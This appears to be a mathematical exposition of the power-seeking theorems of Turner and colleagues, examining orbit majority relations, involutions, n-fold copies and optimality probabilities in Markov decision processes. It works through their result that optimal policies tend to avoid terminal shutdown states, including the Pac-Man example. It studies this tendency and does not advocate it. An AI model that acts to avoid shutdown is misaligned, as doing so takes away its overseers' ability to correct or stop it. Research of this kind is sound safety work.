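The majority relation counts winners and ignores margins, yet it implies the third relation, which compares averages. Drawing a reward function from an exchangeable distribution is the same as drawing one and then shuffling its values at random among the states. The third relation therefore holds exactly when, in the orbit of every single reward function, the total POWER of A is at least the total POWER of B. The majority relation implies this only because it covers distributions as well as single reward functions. An exchangeable distribution already averages over all the shuffles, margins included, and is the only member of its own orbit, so the majority relation can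 hold there only if A's average POWER is at least B's.

Neither implication can be reversed. For the first, the three-outcome environment is a counterexample, since s2 has the majority over s1 without dominating it. For the second, the counterexample is another environment with five states, in which the agent never has a real choice. State t1 leads to the terminal state x. State t2 leads to the terminal state y or z, each with probability 1/2. The POWER of t1 is the mean reward of x, and the POWER of t2 is the average of the mean rewards of y and z. An exchangeable distribution gives all states the same mean reward, so t1 and t2 have equal POWER under every such distribution, and the third relation holds in both directions.

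The majority relation holds in neither direction. If one state has reward 1 and the others have 0, t1 has more POWER when the 1 is on x, and t2 has more when it is on y or z, so t2 has the majority by 2 to 1. If one state has reward 0 and the others have 1, t2 has more POWER when the 0 is on x, and t1 has more when it is on y or z, so t1 has the majority by 2 to 1. The table adds three longer orbits, also calculated directly.

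| Rewards to distribute | Orbit members | Favour t1 (sure outcome) | Favour t2 (coin flip) | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 120 | 52 | 52 | 16 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 100 | 120 | 44 | 68 | 8 |
| 0, 97, 98, 99, 100 | 120 | 68 | 44 | 8 |

The sure outcome beats the coin flip exactly when the reward of x is above the average of the three terminal rewards. If one reward is very high, the other two fall below the average, so the coin flip wins under most permutations. If one is very low, the sure outcome usually wins. In both cases the two states have the same total POWER over the orbit, because the state that wins less often wins by a larger margin.

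The same comparison explains why Turner and colleagues require an involution rather than just any permutation. Let one state lead to x, y and z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and another with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The second lottery is the first with each probability moved from x to y, from y to z or from z to x. Because the lotteries differ only by a permutation, the two states have equal average POWER under every exchangeable distribution. But the first state has more POWER than the second exactly when the reward of x exceeds the average of the rewards of y and z. The sure outcome beats the coin flip under the same condition, so here too the state favoured by the majority varies between orbits.

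This pair is also a counterexample to part of a result by Tarsney. Tarsney allows any permutation, and argues that an agent with randomly generated goals is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or its permuted version. One distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions gives a randomly chosen outcome utility 1 and the other two utility 0 with probability 0.99, and otherwise draws all three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Under this distribution, the agent prefers the first lottery with probability 0.335 and the second with probability 0.665. The argument works if the permutation is an involution, because permuting the utilities once then exchanges the two lotteries, and the permuted utilities are as likely as the original ones.

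## Where the relation fails to rank states

The first and third of these relations are transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Both compare two numbers, under each reward function or under each exchangeable distribution, and the ordering of numbers is transitive. The orbit majority, which lies between them, is not transitive, so it is not a partial order. A partial order must be reflexive, transitive and antisymmetric, where antisymmetric means that two different items never rank at least as high as each other.

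The relation is reflexive, because no state has strictly more POWER than itself, so both counts are 0. It is not antisymmetric, since the upper and lower right states of the eight-state environment always have equal POWER, but many useful rankings allow ties. It is also not transitive, which matters more, because even if state A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, A may not rank at least as high as C.

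### Draws and unranked pairs

If the relation holds in both directions, two states draw in every orbit, whatever rewards are being distributed. If it holds in neither direction, as with the sure outcome and the coin flip, the states are unranked, and the result depends on the rewards.

Some unranked pairs are probably the price of any comparison that does without the agent's goal, as Tarsney concludes for decision trees.

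If the agent has no real choice from either state, a one-way ranking is impossible. Replacing every reward r with 1−r changes each state's POWER from p to 1−p, which reverses every comparison. A state that wins one orbit therefore loses the reversed orbit by the same score, so the two states either draw on every orbit or are unranked.

### Three lotteries

The following counterexample to transitivity is a direct calculation from the definition. An environment has six states, of which 1, 2 and 3 are terminal. The other three, u, v and w, have one action each, which leads to the terminal states with these probabilities:

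- from u: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2
- from v: 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2
- from w: 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5

The POWER of each state is the expected reward of its lottery, whatever the discount rate. The table gives each state's POWER for two orbits. It omits the members that put the odd reward on u, v or w, where all three states tie.

| Reward function | POWER of u | POWER of v | POWER of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on state 1, 0 elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
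| 1 on state 2, 0 elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 on state 3, 0 elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0 on state 1, 1 elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0 on state 2, 1 elsewhere | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0 on state 3, 1 elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The lotteries of u and v differ only in states 1 and 2, so u has more POWER exactly when state 1 has a higher mean reward than state 2. Swapping the rewards of those two states reverses the result, so u and v draw in every orbit, not just the two in the table. Likewise, v has more POWER than w exactly when state 2 has a higher mean reward than state 3, so they also draw in every orbit.

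But u and w are unranked, because u wins by 2 to 1 when the reward function has a single 1, and w wins by 2 to 1 when it has a single 0. The relation therefore holds from u to v and from v to w, but not between u and w in either direction. We also can't treat a draw as equality, since v draws with both u and w, which do not draw with each other.

Subtracting one lottery from the other shows where the asymmetry comes from. For u and v the differences are 0.2, −0.2 and 0, and reversing all the signs gives the same list in a different order. For u and w they are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, so u has two small advantages and one large disadvantage. It therefore beats w when the reward of state 3 is below a weighted average of the other two rewards, with weight 2/3 on state 1 and 1/3 on state 2.

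Suppose the three terminal states have different rewards. If the middle reward is in the bottom third of the range from the lowest to the highest, u wins for four of the six ways of assigning the rewards to the terminal states. If it is in the middle third, u and w each win for three. If it is in the top third, w wins for four.

### Why a copy needs an involution

One swap turns the lottery of u into that of v, and another turns the lottery of v into that of w. Done in sequence, the swaps move the probability on state 1 to state 3, the probability on state 3 to state 2, and the probability on state 2 to state 1. This three-way rotation is not an involution, and because the three probabilities all differ, no other permutation turns u's lottery into w's. So in Turner and colleagues' sense, v contains a copy of u and w contains a copy of v, but w does not contain a copy of u.

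If the definition of a copy allowed any permutation, containing a copy would be transitive, because the composition of two permutations is a permutation. But the theorem that a copy guarantees an orbit majority would then fail for u and w, and for the earlier pair of rotated lotteries.

The proof by Turner and colleagues uses the involution at one particular step. Suppose state B contains a copy of state A by way of φ, and some distribution D gives A more POWER than B. The aim is to show that φ·D gives B more. The argument strings together three inequalities:

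POWER(A | φ·D) ≤ POWER(B | φ·φ·D) = POWER(B | D) < POWER(A | D) ≤ POWER(B | φ·D).

The last inequality holds because B has a relabelled version of every option of A that could be uniquely best, and φ moves the rewards along with the labels. The first follows from the same reasoning applied to φ·D. The equality between them requires φ·φ·D = D, which is guaranteed if φ is an involution but not if it is a rotation.

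The table shows why a rotation fails. With the 1 on state 2, u has POWER 0.3 and w has 0.2. The rotation moves the 1 to state 1, where u has 0.5 and w has 0.3. It therefore pairs two members that both give u more POWER than w, rather than pairing one that gives u more with one that gives w more.

For exchangeable distributions any permutation will do, because φ·D and D are the same distribution and the last inequality is enough by itself.

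### Chains that do hold

Turner and Tadepalli prove a weaker property, which they call limited transitivity. It applies to any quantities f₁ and f₂ that depend on the reward function or distribution. If f₁ ≥most f₂, f₀ is never below f₁, and f₃ is never above f₂, then f₀ ≥most f₃.

The proof works by counting the members of an orbit. Every member that makes f₁ larger than f₂ also makes f₀ larger than f₃, so at least as many members put f₀ above f₃ as put f₁ above f₂. Every member that makes f₃ larger than f₀ also makes f₂ larger than f₁, so at most as many members put f₃ above f₀ as put f₂ above f₁. Therefore f₀ does at least as well against f₃ as f₁ does against f₂.

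The copy condition does not rank the upper left state of the eight-state environment against ∅, but this lemma does. The upper left state contains no copy of ∅ because both of its visit distributions involve two states. An agent in the upper left can go down and then stay in the lower left forever, so the POWER of the upper left state is at least the mean reward of the lower left state. The POWER of ∅ is the mean reward of ∅. Swapping the lower left state and ∅ exchanges their mean rewards, so in every orbit each mean is greater than the other equally often. By the lemma, the upper left state has at least as much POWER as ∅ for most distributions.

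The lemma allows only one majority comparison in the chain, and the comparisons on either side of it must hold for every member. In the three-lottery example, both comparisons are majority comparisons, so the lemma does not apply.

Majority comparisons are transitive when each quantity can only be 0 or 1. An example is Turner and Tadepalli's indicator of whether a given set of lotteries includes a best one, evaluated for single reward functions. For such quantities, f₁ exceeds f₂ at a member of the orbit only if f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0. Members where both are 1 add equally to both counts, so the majority goes to whichever quantity equals 1 more often in the orbit, and comparing these counts is transitive. POWER can take many values, so no such count decides the majority.

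### Pairwise majorities and joint rankings

The combined ranking of a chain of states may hold for only a minority of an orbit, even when every pair in the chain is ranked. Turner and colleagues warn of this in a footnote about ∅, the lower left state and the lower right state. Their theorem ranks each pair, but the distributions that give ∅ less POWER than the lower left state may differ from those that give the lower left state less POWER than the lower right state.

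A simple environment shows how large the gap can be. Three states lead to one, two and three terminal states, none of them shared, and from each state the agent can reach any of its terminal states. If all rewards are different, the POWER of each state is the highest reward among its terminal states. As in the three-outcome environment, the state with two options has more POWER than the state with one for 2/3 of the orbit. By the same reasoning, the state with three options has more POWER than the state with two for 3/5 of the orbit, and more than the state with one for 3/4.

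For the full ranking, the state with three options must have the best of all six terminal rewards, which happens for 1/2 of the orbit. The state with two options must then beat the state with one, which happens for 2/3 of those members. So all three comparisons come out as expected for only 1/3 of the orbit. The other rankings are less common still:

| Ranking by number of options, highest POWER first | Share of the orbit |
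|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 20/60 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 15/60 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10/60 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6/60 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 5/60 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4/60 |

If one comparison holds for a share p of an orbit and another for a share q, both hold for at least a share p + q − 1 of the orbit. Here that minimum is 2/3 + 3/5 − 1, or 4/15. If two comparisons each hold for exactly half of an orbit, there may be no member for which both hold.

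In some orbits, the joint ranking of the three states in the footnote holds for even less than 1/3 of the members. One example is the orbit of a reward function with eight different values, when the discount rate is close enough to 0. The power of the lower left state and that of the lower right state are then each roughly determined by the better of two rewards, and the power of ∅ by a single reward. The ranking requires the lower right state to have the best of these five rewards, which is true for 2/5 of the orbit, and the lower left state to beat ∅, which is true for 2/3 of those members. It therefore holds for 4/15 of the orbit, or 10,752 of its 40,320 members.

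### Condorcet's paradox and cycles

Turner and colleagues picture orbit members as voters, which suggests a comparison with Condorcet's paradox, the best-known failure of majority voting. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, one third of a group ranks x first, y second and z third, another third ranks them y, z, x, and the last third ranks them z, x, y. Each voter has a consistent ranking, yet two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x.

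This pattern can occur within an orbit. In the earlier example, if we replace v with a state k that leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the lotteries for u, w and k are rotations of one another. If the single 1 is on state 1, the order from highest to lowest POWER is u, w, k. If it is on state 2, the order is k, u, w, and if it is on state 3, the order is w, k, u. So u beats w, w beats k, and k beats u, each by 2 to 1, and all three tie when the 1 is on any other state.

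An election has one electorate, but the orbit majority relation ranks two states only if the result is the same in every orbit. When the reward function has a single 0 instead of a single 1, all three results reverse: w beats u, k beats w, and u beats k. The results within either orbit form a Condorcet cycle, but no pair has the same winner in both, so the relation leaves all three pairs unranked.

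For POWER over all bounded distributions, every comparison in a cycle must be a draw. This too follows from the definitions. Suppose A ≥most B, B ≥most C and C ≥most A. By Turner and colleagues' lemma on one-member orbits, all three states have equal POWER under every exchangeable distribution. Now take any distribution D whose orbit has m ≥ 2 members. An even mixture of all m members is exchangeable, so A's POWER minus B's sums to 0 across the orbit.

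Next, we form D′ by mixing every member of the orbit except D in equal parts. Since all the leads add up to 0, A's lead under D′ is −1/(m−1) times its lead under D. The other members of the orbit of D′ each leave out a different member of the original orbit, so every vote reverses. If A won the orbit of D, B would win the orbit of D′ by the same score, which would contradict A ≥most B. A and B must therefore draw in every orbit, and the same argument applies to the other two pairs.

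The argument relies on POWER being an average, which means that the POWER of a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of their POWERs. The majority relation is also defined for quantities without this property, and these can form a cycle of outright wins. For example, suppose a decision procedure has a parameter that can be 1, 2 or 3, and three quantities rank in Condorcet's pattern across those values. If the class contains no other parameter values, these values form its only orbit, and each quantity beats the next by 2 to 1 in that orbit.

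Although outright wins cannot form a cycle for POWER, they can still fail to be transitive. Go back to u, v and w, and give the agent more choice in the first two:

- v⁺ offers v's lottery and another with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.
- u⁺ offers u's lottery and two others, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Swapping states 1 and 2 turns both lotteries of v⁺ into lotteries of u⁺, and swapping states 2 and 3 turns w's lottery into one of v⁺'s. In each case, the state with more lotteries has an extra one that is uniquely best for some reward function. Turner and colleagues prove that a copy gives a majority, and that an extra option of this kind keeps the relation from also holding in reverse. So u⁺ has a majority over v⁺ and v⁺ has one over w, but neither relation holds in reverse.

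Yet u⁺ does not have a majority over w. A counterexample is the orbit of reward functions that assign 0 to one state and 1 to the others. If the 0 is on state 1, u⁺ has POWER 0.6 and w has 0.7. If it is on state 2, u⁺ has 0.7 and w has 0.8. If it is on state 3, u⁺ has 0.8 and w has 0.5. So w has more POWER than u⁺ for two of the three reward functions. The chain still supports the weaker conclusion that u⁺ has at least as much POWER as w on average, under every bounded exchangeable distribution.

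## How large the majority is

The orbit majority relation does not measure the size of the majority. It holds if state A has more POWER than state B for 51 members of an orbit and less for 49, just as it would at 99 to 1. Turner and colleagues left open whether the tendency is stronger in an environment where a million involutions support their theorem than in one where a single involution does. Turner and Tadepalli proved that it can be, provided that the involutions lead to different copies.

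### The n-fold relation and n copies

For any number n of at least 1, write POWER(A) ≥ⁿmost POWER(B) when the following holds in every orbit:

number of members that give A more POWER than B
≥ n × number of members that give A less POWER than B.

When n = 1, this relation is the original one. In the three-outcome environment, the majority for s2 over s1 is 80 to 40, 5 to 2 or 4 to 1, depending on the orbit, and is never smaller than 2 to 1. The relation therefore seems to hold there with n = 2, and a general theorem confirms it.

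The theorem compares two finite sets of options, a smaller set S and a larger set L. Each option is a vector with one entry per state, such as a visit distribution. L contains n copies of S if there are involutions φ₁, …, φₙ that meet two conditions:

- Each φᵢ turns S into a set Lᵢ that lies inside L.
- Each φᵢ leaves every other copy Lⱼ in place.

In the three-outcome environment, S has one option, "always x", and L has two, "always y" and "always z". L contains two copies of S because one involution swaps x with y and leaves z fixed, and another swaps x with z and leaves y fixed.

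The second condition prevents double counting. In the eight-state environment, 76 involutions swap ∅ with the lower right state, because the other six states can also trade places in various ways. All 76 turn "always ∅" into "always lower right" and "always lower right" back into "always ∅", so together they provide only one copy.

Turner and Tadepalli note that, by their definition, a set contains n copies of itself for every n, because the identity permutation leaves everything in place. This oddity is harmless because if L includes all of S, no reward function can make S better than L. The count in favour of S is then 0, and so is any multiple of it.

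### Why n copies give a majority of n to one

V(L | D) is the average value of the best option in L when the reward function comes from the distribution D. Relabelling the options and the rewards together does not change this average, and adding options cannot lower it.

Suppose D favours the smaller set S, so V(S | D) is greater than V(L | D). As in the proof for a single copy, φᵢ exchanges the values of S and Lᵢ, so φᵢ·D favours L. Each member of the orbit that favours S therefore gives n members that favour L, namely φ₁·D, …, φₙ·D.

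It remains to show that no favourable member appears twice. Under φᵢ·D, every copy other than Lᵢ has the same value as under D, because φᵢ leaves it in place. That value is at most V(L | D), which is less than V(S | D), the value Lᵢ now has. So Lᵢ is strictly the best of the n copies under φᵢ·D. Since the best copy determines which involution was used, two different involutions cannot produce the same member, even when applied to different members. A single involution cannot send two members to the same place, because it can be undone. So the orbit has at least n favourable members for each unfavourable one.

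Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem 3.6 extends the count to decision rules other than optimisation. It requires n permutations that reverse every unfavourable result, stay inside the permitted class and never produce the same member twice. For average optimal value, they prove that L need only contain n copies of the options in S that could be uniquely best, and this holds for every bounded distribution.

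To apply it to POWER, one has to use future visit distributions, which leave out the first visit to the starting state. If the first visit were included, every involution would have to swap the two starting states, so each would move the copies made by the others, and n could not exceed 1. Without the first visit, the lower right state offers "always lower right" and "always upper right", which are two copies of "always ∅", so it has a majority of at least 2 to 1 over ∅ in every orbit. Against the lower left state it has no guarantee above 1 to 1, since the two states tied when a single state had reward 1.

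### From a ratio to a share

If A has a majority of n to one over B, at least n/(n+1) of the members of every orbit give A at least as much POWER as B. If u members of an orbit give B more POWER, at least nu give A more, so the orbit has at least (n+1)u members and at most 1/(n+1) of them give B more. The guaranteed share for A is 1/2 for n = 1, 2/3 for n = 2 and 3/4 for n = 3. For n = 1,000,000, at most one member in 1,000,001 gives B more POWER.

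Ties count as agreement here, as they did for n = 1. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a blog post that preceded the paper, includes the conjecture that the larger set is strictly better for at least n/(n+1) of the variants of almost every reward function.

A larger n also gives a stronger guarantee about joint rankings. If two comparisons each hold with factor n, both hold together for at least (n−1)/(n+1) of every orbit. This bound is 0 for n = 1, which is why two pairwise majorities guaranteed nothing about the combined ranking. It is 50% for n = 3 and 98% for n = 99.

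### Three quarters of every orbit

The best-known figure for the eight-state environment is for long-run average reward (γ = 1). It comes from a theorem about which recurrent state distributions (RSDs) are best, so it compares chances of being optimal rather than POWER.

Theorem D.11 of Turner and Tadepalli compares two sets of RSDs, S and L, that are available from the same state. It requires that L contain n copies of S, and that any RSD outside both sets that could be uniquely best have no state in common with the RSDs inside them. Then, in every orbit, for each member that makes L less likely than S to include an optimal RSD, at least n members make it more likely. The second condition keeps the involutions from disturbing an outside RSD that could be best. The theorem holds for all distributions, bounded or not. For a single reward function, each probability is 1 or 0.

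Corollary D.12 applies this to states where the agent can stay forever. Suppose S consists of k such states and the agent can also reach at least nk others. Let L be the set of all available RSDs not in S. Then S and L together contain every available RSD, so the second condition holds automatically and L has a majority of n to one.

From the start state, the agent can stay forever in ∅, the lower left, the lower right or the upper right. With k = 1 and n = 3, avoiding ∅ is optimal for at least three quarters of the reward functions in every orbit, though going there may be equally good. The 2021 version guaranteed only half.

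As a check, we can count one orbit in full. The rewards 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 have 8!/(2! × 2! × 3!) = 1,680 arrangements. The state ∅ is strictly best if its reward is higher than the reward of each of the other three states where the agent can stay, and higher than the average reward from alternating between the lower left and upper left states.

| Reward of ∅ | Arrangements | ∅ strictly best | ∅ ties for best | Another RSD strictly best |
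|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 210 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 420 | 108 | 122 | 190 |
| 1 | 420 | 3 | 27 | 390 |
| 0 | 630 | 0 | 0 | 630 |
| Total | 1,680 | 321 | 149 | 1,210 |

The three cases in the third row occur only when all three 0s are on the other states where the agent can stay and the remaining 1 is in the upper left. ∅ is strictly best for 321 arrangements, or 19.1%, and avoiding ∅ is optimal for the other 80.9%. The ratio of 1,210 to 321 is about 3.8 to 1, compared with the guaranteed 3 to 1.

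Other orbits meet the bound exactly. One example is the orbit with rewards −1, −10, −100 and so on down to −10,000,000. If ∅ has a higher reward than the lower left state, the lower left reward is at least ten times as negative, so alternating can't beat ∅ however good the upper left is. ∅ is therefore best whenever it has the highest reward of the four states where the agent can stay, which is true for exactly a quarter of the 40,320 members. If the rewards are instead 1, 10, 100 and so on, alternating beats ∅ whenever the upper left has a higher reward than ∅. ∅ is then best only when its reward is the highest of five, the fifth being the upper left's, which is true for a fifth of the orbit.

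The three-quarters bound combines one copy from the left room with two from the right, so it does not mean that either room alone has more POWER than ∅ for three quarters of an orbit. The table compares the separate bounds for each room with direct counts for γ = 1, and treats ties as agreement.

| Statement | Copies | Guaranteed share | Negative powers of ten | Positive powers of ten | The 1,680 arrangements |
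|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left has at least as much POWER as ∅ | 1 | 50% | 50% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Lower right has at least as much POWER as ∅ | 2 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 72.0% |
| Avoiding ∅ is optimal from the start state | 3 | 75% | 75% | 80% | 80.9% |

### Fractions of a copy

The theorem counts only whole copies of the smaller set. Suppose one state leads to two terminal states and another leads to three. The set of three contains one copy of the set of two, with one terminal state left over, so the theorem guarantees a ratio of only 1 to 1. If all the rewards are different, the actual majority is 3 to 2.

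Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that such fractions count too, at least for the probability that each set includes an optimal option. The gain is small for large sets. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* gives the example of an agent with two outcomes if it dies and 51 if it lives. The 51 outcomes can hold 25 whole copies of the two, which guarantees 25/26 of every orbit, or 96.15%. The fractional version would guarantee 51/53, or 96.23%.

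For a single reward function and terminal outcomes like these, counting confirms the fraction. If the highest reward among the 53 outcomes occurs once, it can be in any of 51 places in the larger set or two in the smaller. If it occurs twice, both copies are in the larger set in 1,275 placements and in the smaller set in only one, so repeated top rewards increase the majority. The value of n also depends on how finely the model divides outcomes into states.

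### Share, size and probability

It is easy to read a majority of n to one as a measure of how much more POWER one state has, or of how likely an agent is to have a reward function that favours it. The theorem bounds neither. For the lower right state and ∅, with independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the three quantities are all different:

- The orbit has one member, and it favours the lower right state, so the share that agrees is 100%.
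- The lower right state has POWER 2/3 and ∅ has 1/2, a difference of 1/6.
- A reward function drawn from the distribution gives the lower right state more POWER with probability 2/3.

Dividing every reward by 1,000 reduces the difference in POWER to 1/6,000 and leaves the other two figures unchanged. So even when the majority is a million to one, the difference in POWER can be too small to matter.

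The probability in the last item assumes that the agent's reward function was drawn from the uniform distribution. The share of an orbit doesn't need this assumption, because it is found by counting members. In the discussion below *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, the author declines to make any claim about which variants people will specify. In a note from May 2023, the author stands by the narrow technical claims but considers the post practically irrelevant to alignment, partly because real policies are not optimal.

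Converting a share of an orbit into a probability requires an assumption about how unevenly its members are weighted. If no member is more than w times as likely as any other, and the majority is n to one, then the probability of a reward function that favours the smaller set is at most w/(w+n). If n is a million and w is 1,000, this is about 0.1%. With a smaller majority, a modest w is enough to remove the advantage. Of the 1,680 arrangements, 321 favour ∅, and if each of these is only about 4.2 times as likely as each of the others, ∅ is strictly best with probability 1/2. But w can also be large, because a designer who wants the agent to shut down can deliberately put the highest reward on ∅. In that case, no value of n makes ∅ unlikely to be best.

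## From more power to the best action

The counts for ∅ in the eight-state environment supported a claim about positions, that the lower right state has at least as much POWER as ∅, and a claim about choices, that avoiding ∅ is optimal from the start state. The two are easy to confuse, because an agent that can get more from a position seems to have a reason to go there. Thorstad makes a similar distinction between values that would help with many goals and values that many agents are likely to pursue. In an MDP the difference can be worked out exactly, and a state can have more POWER for a majority of the permuted reward functions without going there being optimal for a majority of them.

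### The probability that an action is optimal

Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of an action in a state as the probability that at least one optimal policy takes that action there, for a reward function drawn from D. Actions that tie for best all count as optimal, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1. For a single reward function, each probability is 0 or 1. At γ = 1, the definition uses the policies that remain optimal as γ approaches 1.

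The orbit majority applies to these probabilities as it does to POWER, but the class can now include unbounded rewards because the probabilities exist for every distribution.

An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. To see how this can differ from being optimal, take a single reward function and an action that leads with certainty to state s′. Rearranging the definition of POWER gives the value of being in s′:

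V(s′, γ) = R(s′) + γ/(1−γ) × POWER(s′, γ).

The best action leads to the next state s′ with the highest V, and V includes the reward R(s′) that POWER leaves out. If the left entrance has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, going left is the only optimal action from the start state for any γ between 0 and 1, although all three next states have POWER 0. As γ approaches 1, any difference in POWER outweighs the reward of a single visit.

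Averaging over a distribution introduces a second difference, because POWER depends on how much an agent gains, while optimality probability depends only on how often an action is best. The table gives both for the start state, calculated directly for independent uniform rewards as γ approaches 1.

| Action from the start state | POWER of the next state | Probability that the action is optimal |
|---|---|---|
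| Go right | 2/3 | 113/240, about 47% |
| Go left | 7/12 | 47/160, about 29% |
| Go to ∅ | 1/2 | 113/480, about 24% |

Both columns rank the actions in the same order. But going right is optimal less than half the time, even though Turner and colleagues caption this example "Going right is optimal for most reward functions". This is possible because the majority relation compares right only with left, and the third action is also optimal some of the time.

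### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues gives conditions under which one action has the majority over another at every discount rate. Take the visit distributions from s of all policies that choose a in s, and the visit distributions of all policies that choose a′ there. The proposition requires the set for a to contain a copy of the set for a′. Two conclusions follow, each with a further condition:

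- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a has the majority over a′ for the average POWER of the next state, over all bounded distributions.
- If the agent can get from s to the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these actions in s, or an action with identical effects, then a has the majority over a′ for optimality probability, over all distributions.

If action a also allows a visit distribution that is not in the copy and could be uniquely best from s, then neither majority holds in reverse when 0 < γ < 1.

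The condition about returning is included because the set for a′ contains only policies that choose a′ in s. An agent that could return to s might choose action a the second time. Some plans available from the state after a′ would then be missing from the comparison of the two sets.

A small example shows why optimality needs the condition about other routes. Let x, y and w be terminal states. Action a′ leads to x or w and action a leads to y or w, each with equal probability, while a third action b leads to y with certainty. Swapping x and y turns a′ into a, so the two actions tie on POWER in every orbit. But b is always better than a when y has the highest reward, and no action is always better than a′ when x does. If the rewards are independent and uniform, a′ is optimal with probability 5/12 and a with probability 1/6.

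In the eight-state environment, going right meets all the conditions when compared with going left. The agent can't return to the start state, and it can enter each room only by the matching action. Policies that go left have four visit distributions, because the agent can go first to the upper or lower state, then either stay in the lower state or alternate between the two. Swapping each left-room state with its counterpart turns these into four of the six visit distributions for going right. The other two end with the agent staying in the upper right, and going there directly is uniquely best for some reward functions. So going right has a majority over going left for both POWER and optimality, and neither majority holds in reverse for γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next state's reward matters, and the two actions tie for optimality.

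### The vase

Turner and colleagues also apply the proposition to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. They suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it strictly reduces the available options.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that if a reward function is indifferent to the vase, its optimal policies have no reason to avoid breaking it. The reader also proposed an involution that swaps every state with an intact vase and the matching state with a broken one. It turns each reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, so neither kind can have a majority. Turner replied that the claim was only about breaking the vase immediately, and that an agent that leaves it intact can still break it later and may well tend to do so. The reader thought the same involution refuted the narrower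 claim, and they did not reach agreement.

A model with five states helps to separate the two points. The robot crosses the room in two steps. On the first step it can break the vase or leave it intact, and if the vase is still intact, the robot has the same choice on the second. The five states are the start, halfway across with the vase intact or broken, and across the room with the vase intact or broken. The last two are terminal. The robot reaches the same terminal state whether it breaks the vase on the first step or the second.

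With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the vase ends up broken half the time, as the involution implies. But breaking it on the first step is optimal only a quarter of the time. Even when the broken-vase terminal state is better, the robot can get there just as quickly by waiting, so its first step depends on which halfway state has the higher reward.

The involution does not reverse the choice on the first step. Suppose the better terminal state has a broken vase and the better halfway state has an intact one, so waiting is optimal. After the swap, the better terminal state has an intact vase, and waiting is still optimal. So Turner is right about the first step in this model.

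The reader is also right about robots that do not care about the vase. If the reward is 1 on both terminal states and 0 elsewhere, the two first steps tie. Of the ten reward functions in its orbit, five favour waiting, two favour breaking the vase immediately and three are ties. The majority for waiting comes from variants that reward one state but not its counterpart, and a designer who only wants the robot to cross the room might never specify those variants.

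### Where an agent ends up

Proposition 6.9 requires a close match between everything that can follow two actions, including the order and timing of visits. With long-run average reward, only the recurrent state distributions (RSDs) have to match. Theorem 6.13 of Turner and colleagues is the one-copy version of the theorem behind the three-quarters bound, with the same condition on RSDs outside the two sets. The larger set has the majority when the two sets are compared by their probability of including an optimal RSD. If the larger set also includes an RSD outside the copy, and that RSD could be uniquely optimal, the reverse relation fails.

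Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state where the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, the set of all other RSDs has the majority over staying in the first. If it can also reach a third, the relation does not hold in reverse. From the start state of the eight-state environment, the agent can reach and stay forever in ∅, the lower right or the upper right, among others, so both results apply when ∅ is the first state.

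These results are about where the agent ends up and do not determine which states it passes through. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the middle of a room. Average-optimal policies tend not to keep it there forever, but it may cross that spot on its way elsewhere. In the eight-state environment with independent uniform rewards, ∅ and the lower right state each have about a 24% chance of being the best place to stay. An agent bound for the upper right can still pass through the lower right, since the extra step does not change its average reward.

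An agent cannot pass through ∅ in this way, because it can never leave. Tending not to end up in a terminal state is therefore the same as tending not to enter it, which is how Turner and colleagues get from the corollary to their conclusion about avoiding shutdown.

The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man if the rules of the game stay the same but arbitrary reward functions replace its score. In the paper's example, a ghost will kill the player if the player goes left. Going left leads only to one game-over state, which shows the final position, while the other directions lead to thousands of RSDs. Some reward functions make that game-over state the best outcome, but the corollary implies that average-optimal policies tend not to go left.

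The reader who raised the vase objection pointed out that this argument works only if the ghosts are predictable. If a ghost moves at random, a surviving player can't be certain of reaching any given final position, whereas a player who dies immediately can. The survivor then chooses among lotteries, none of which is a copy of the certain outcome, so the corollary does not apply. The majority may also disappear, as it did when the sure outcome was compared with the coin flip. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the theorem's similarity condition hard to satisfy.

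### When more POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues prove that an action can seek more POWER than another and still be less likely to be optimal (Proposition B.1). In their counterexample, an agent in state s1 can go north to s2 or north-east to s3. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, s2 has POWER 3/4 and s3 has 2/3. Yet the probability that going north is optimal is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for going north-east.

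These numbers come from an environment with five states. From s3 the agent can go to either of two terminal states, s4 and s5. From s2 it can stay or move to s3. The POWER of s2 therefore comes from the best of three rewards, and the POWER of s3 from the best of two. If s2 has the highest of the three rewards, which happens a third of the time, the agent should go north to s2 and stay there. Otherwise it should end up in s4 or s5, and going through s2 wastes a step. With γ just below 1 the loss is small, but it still makes north-east the only optimal action.

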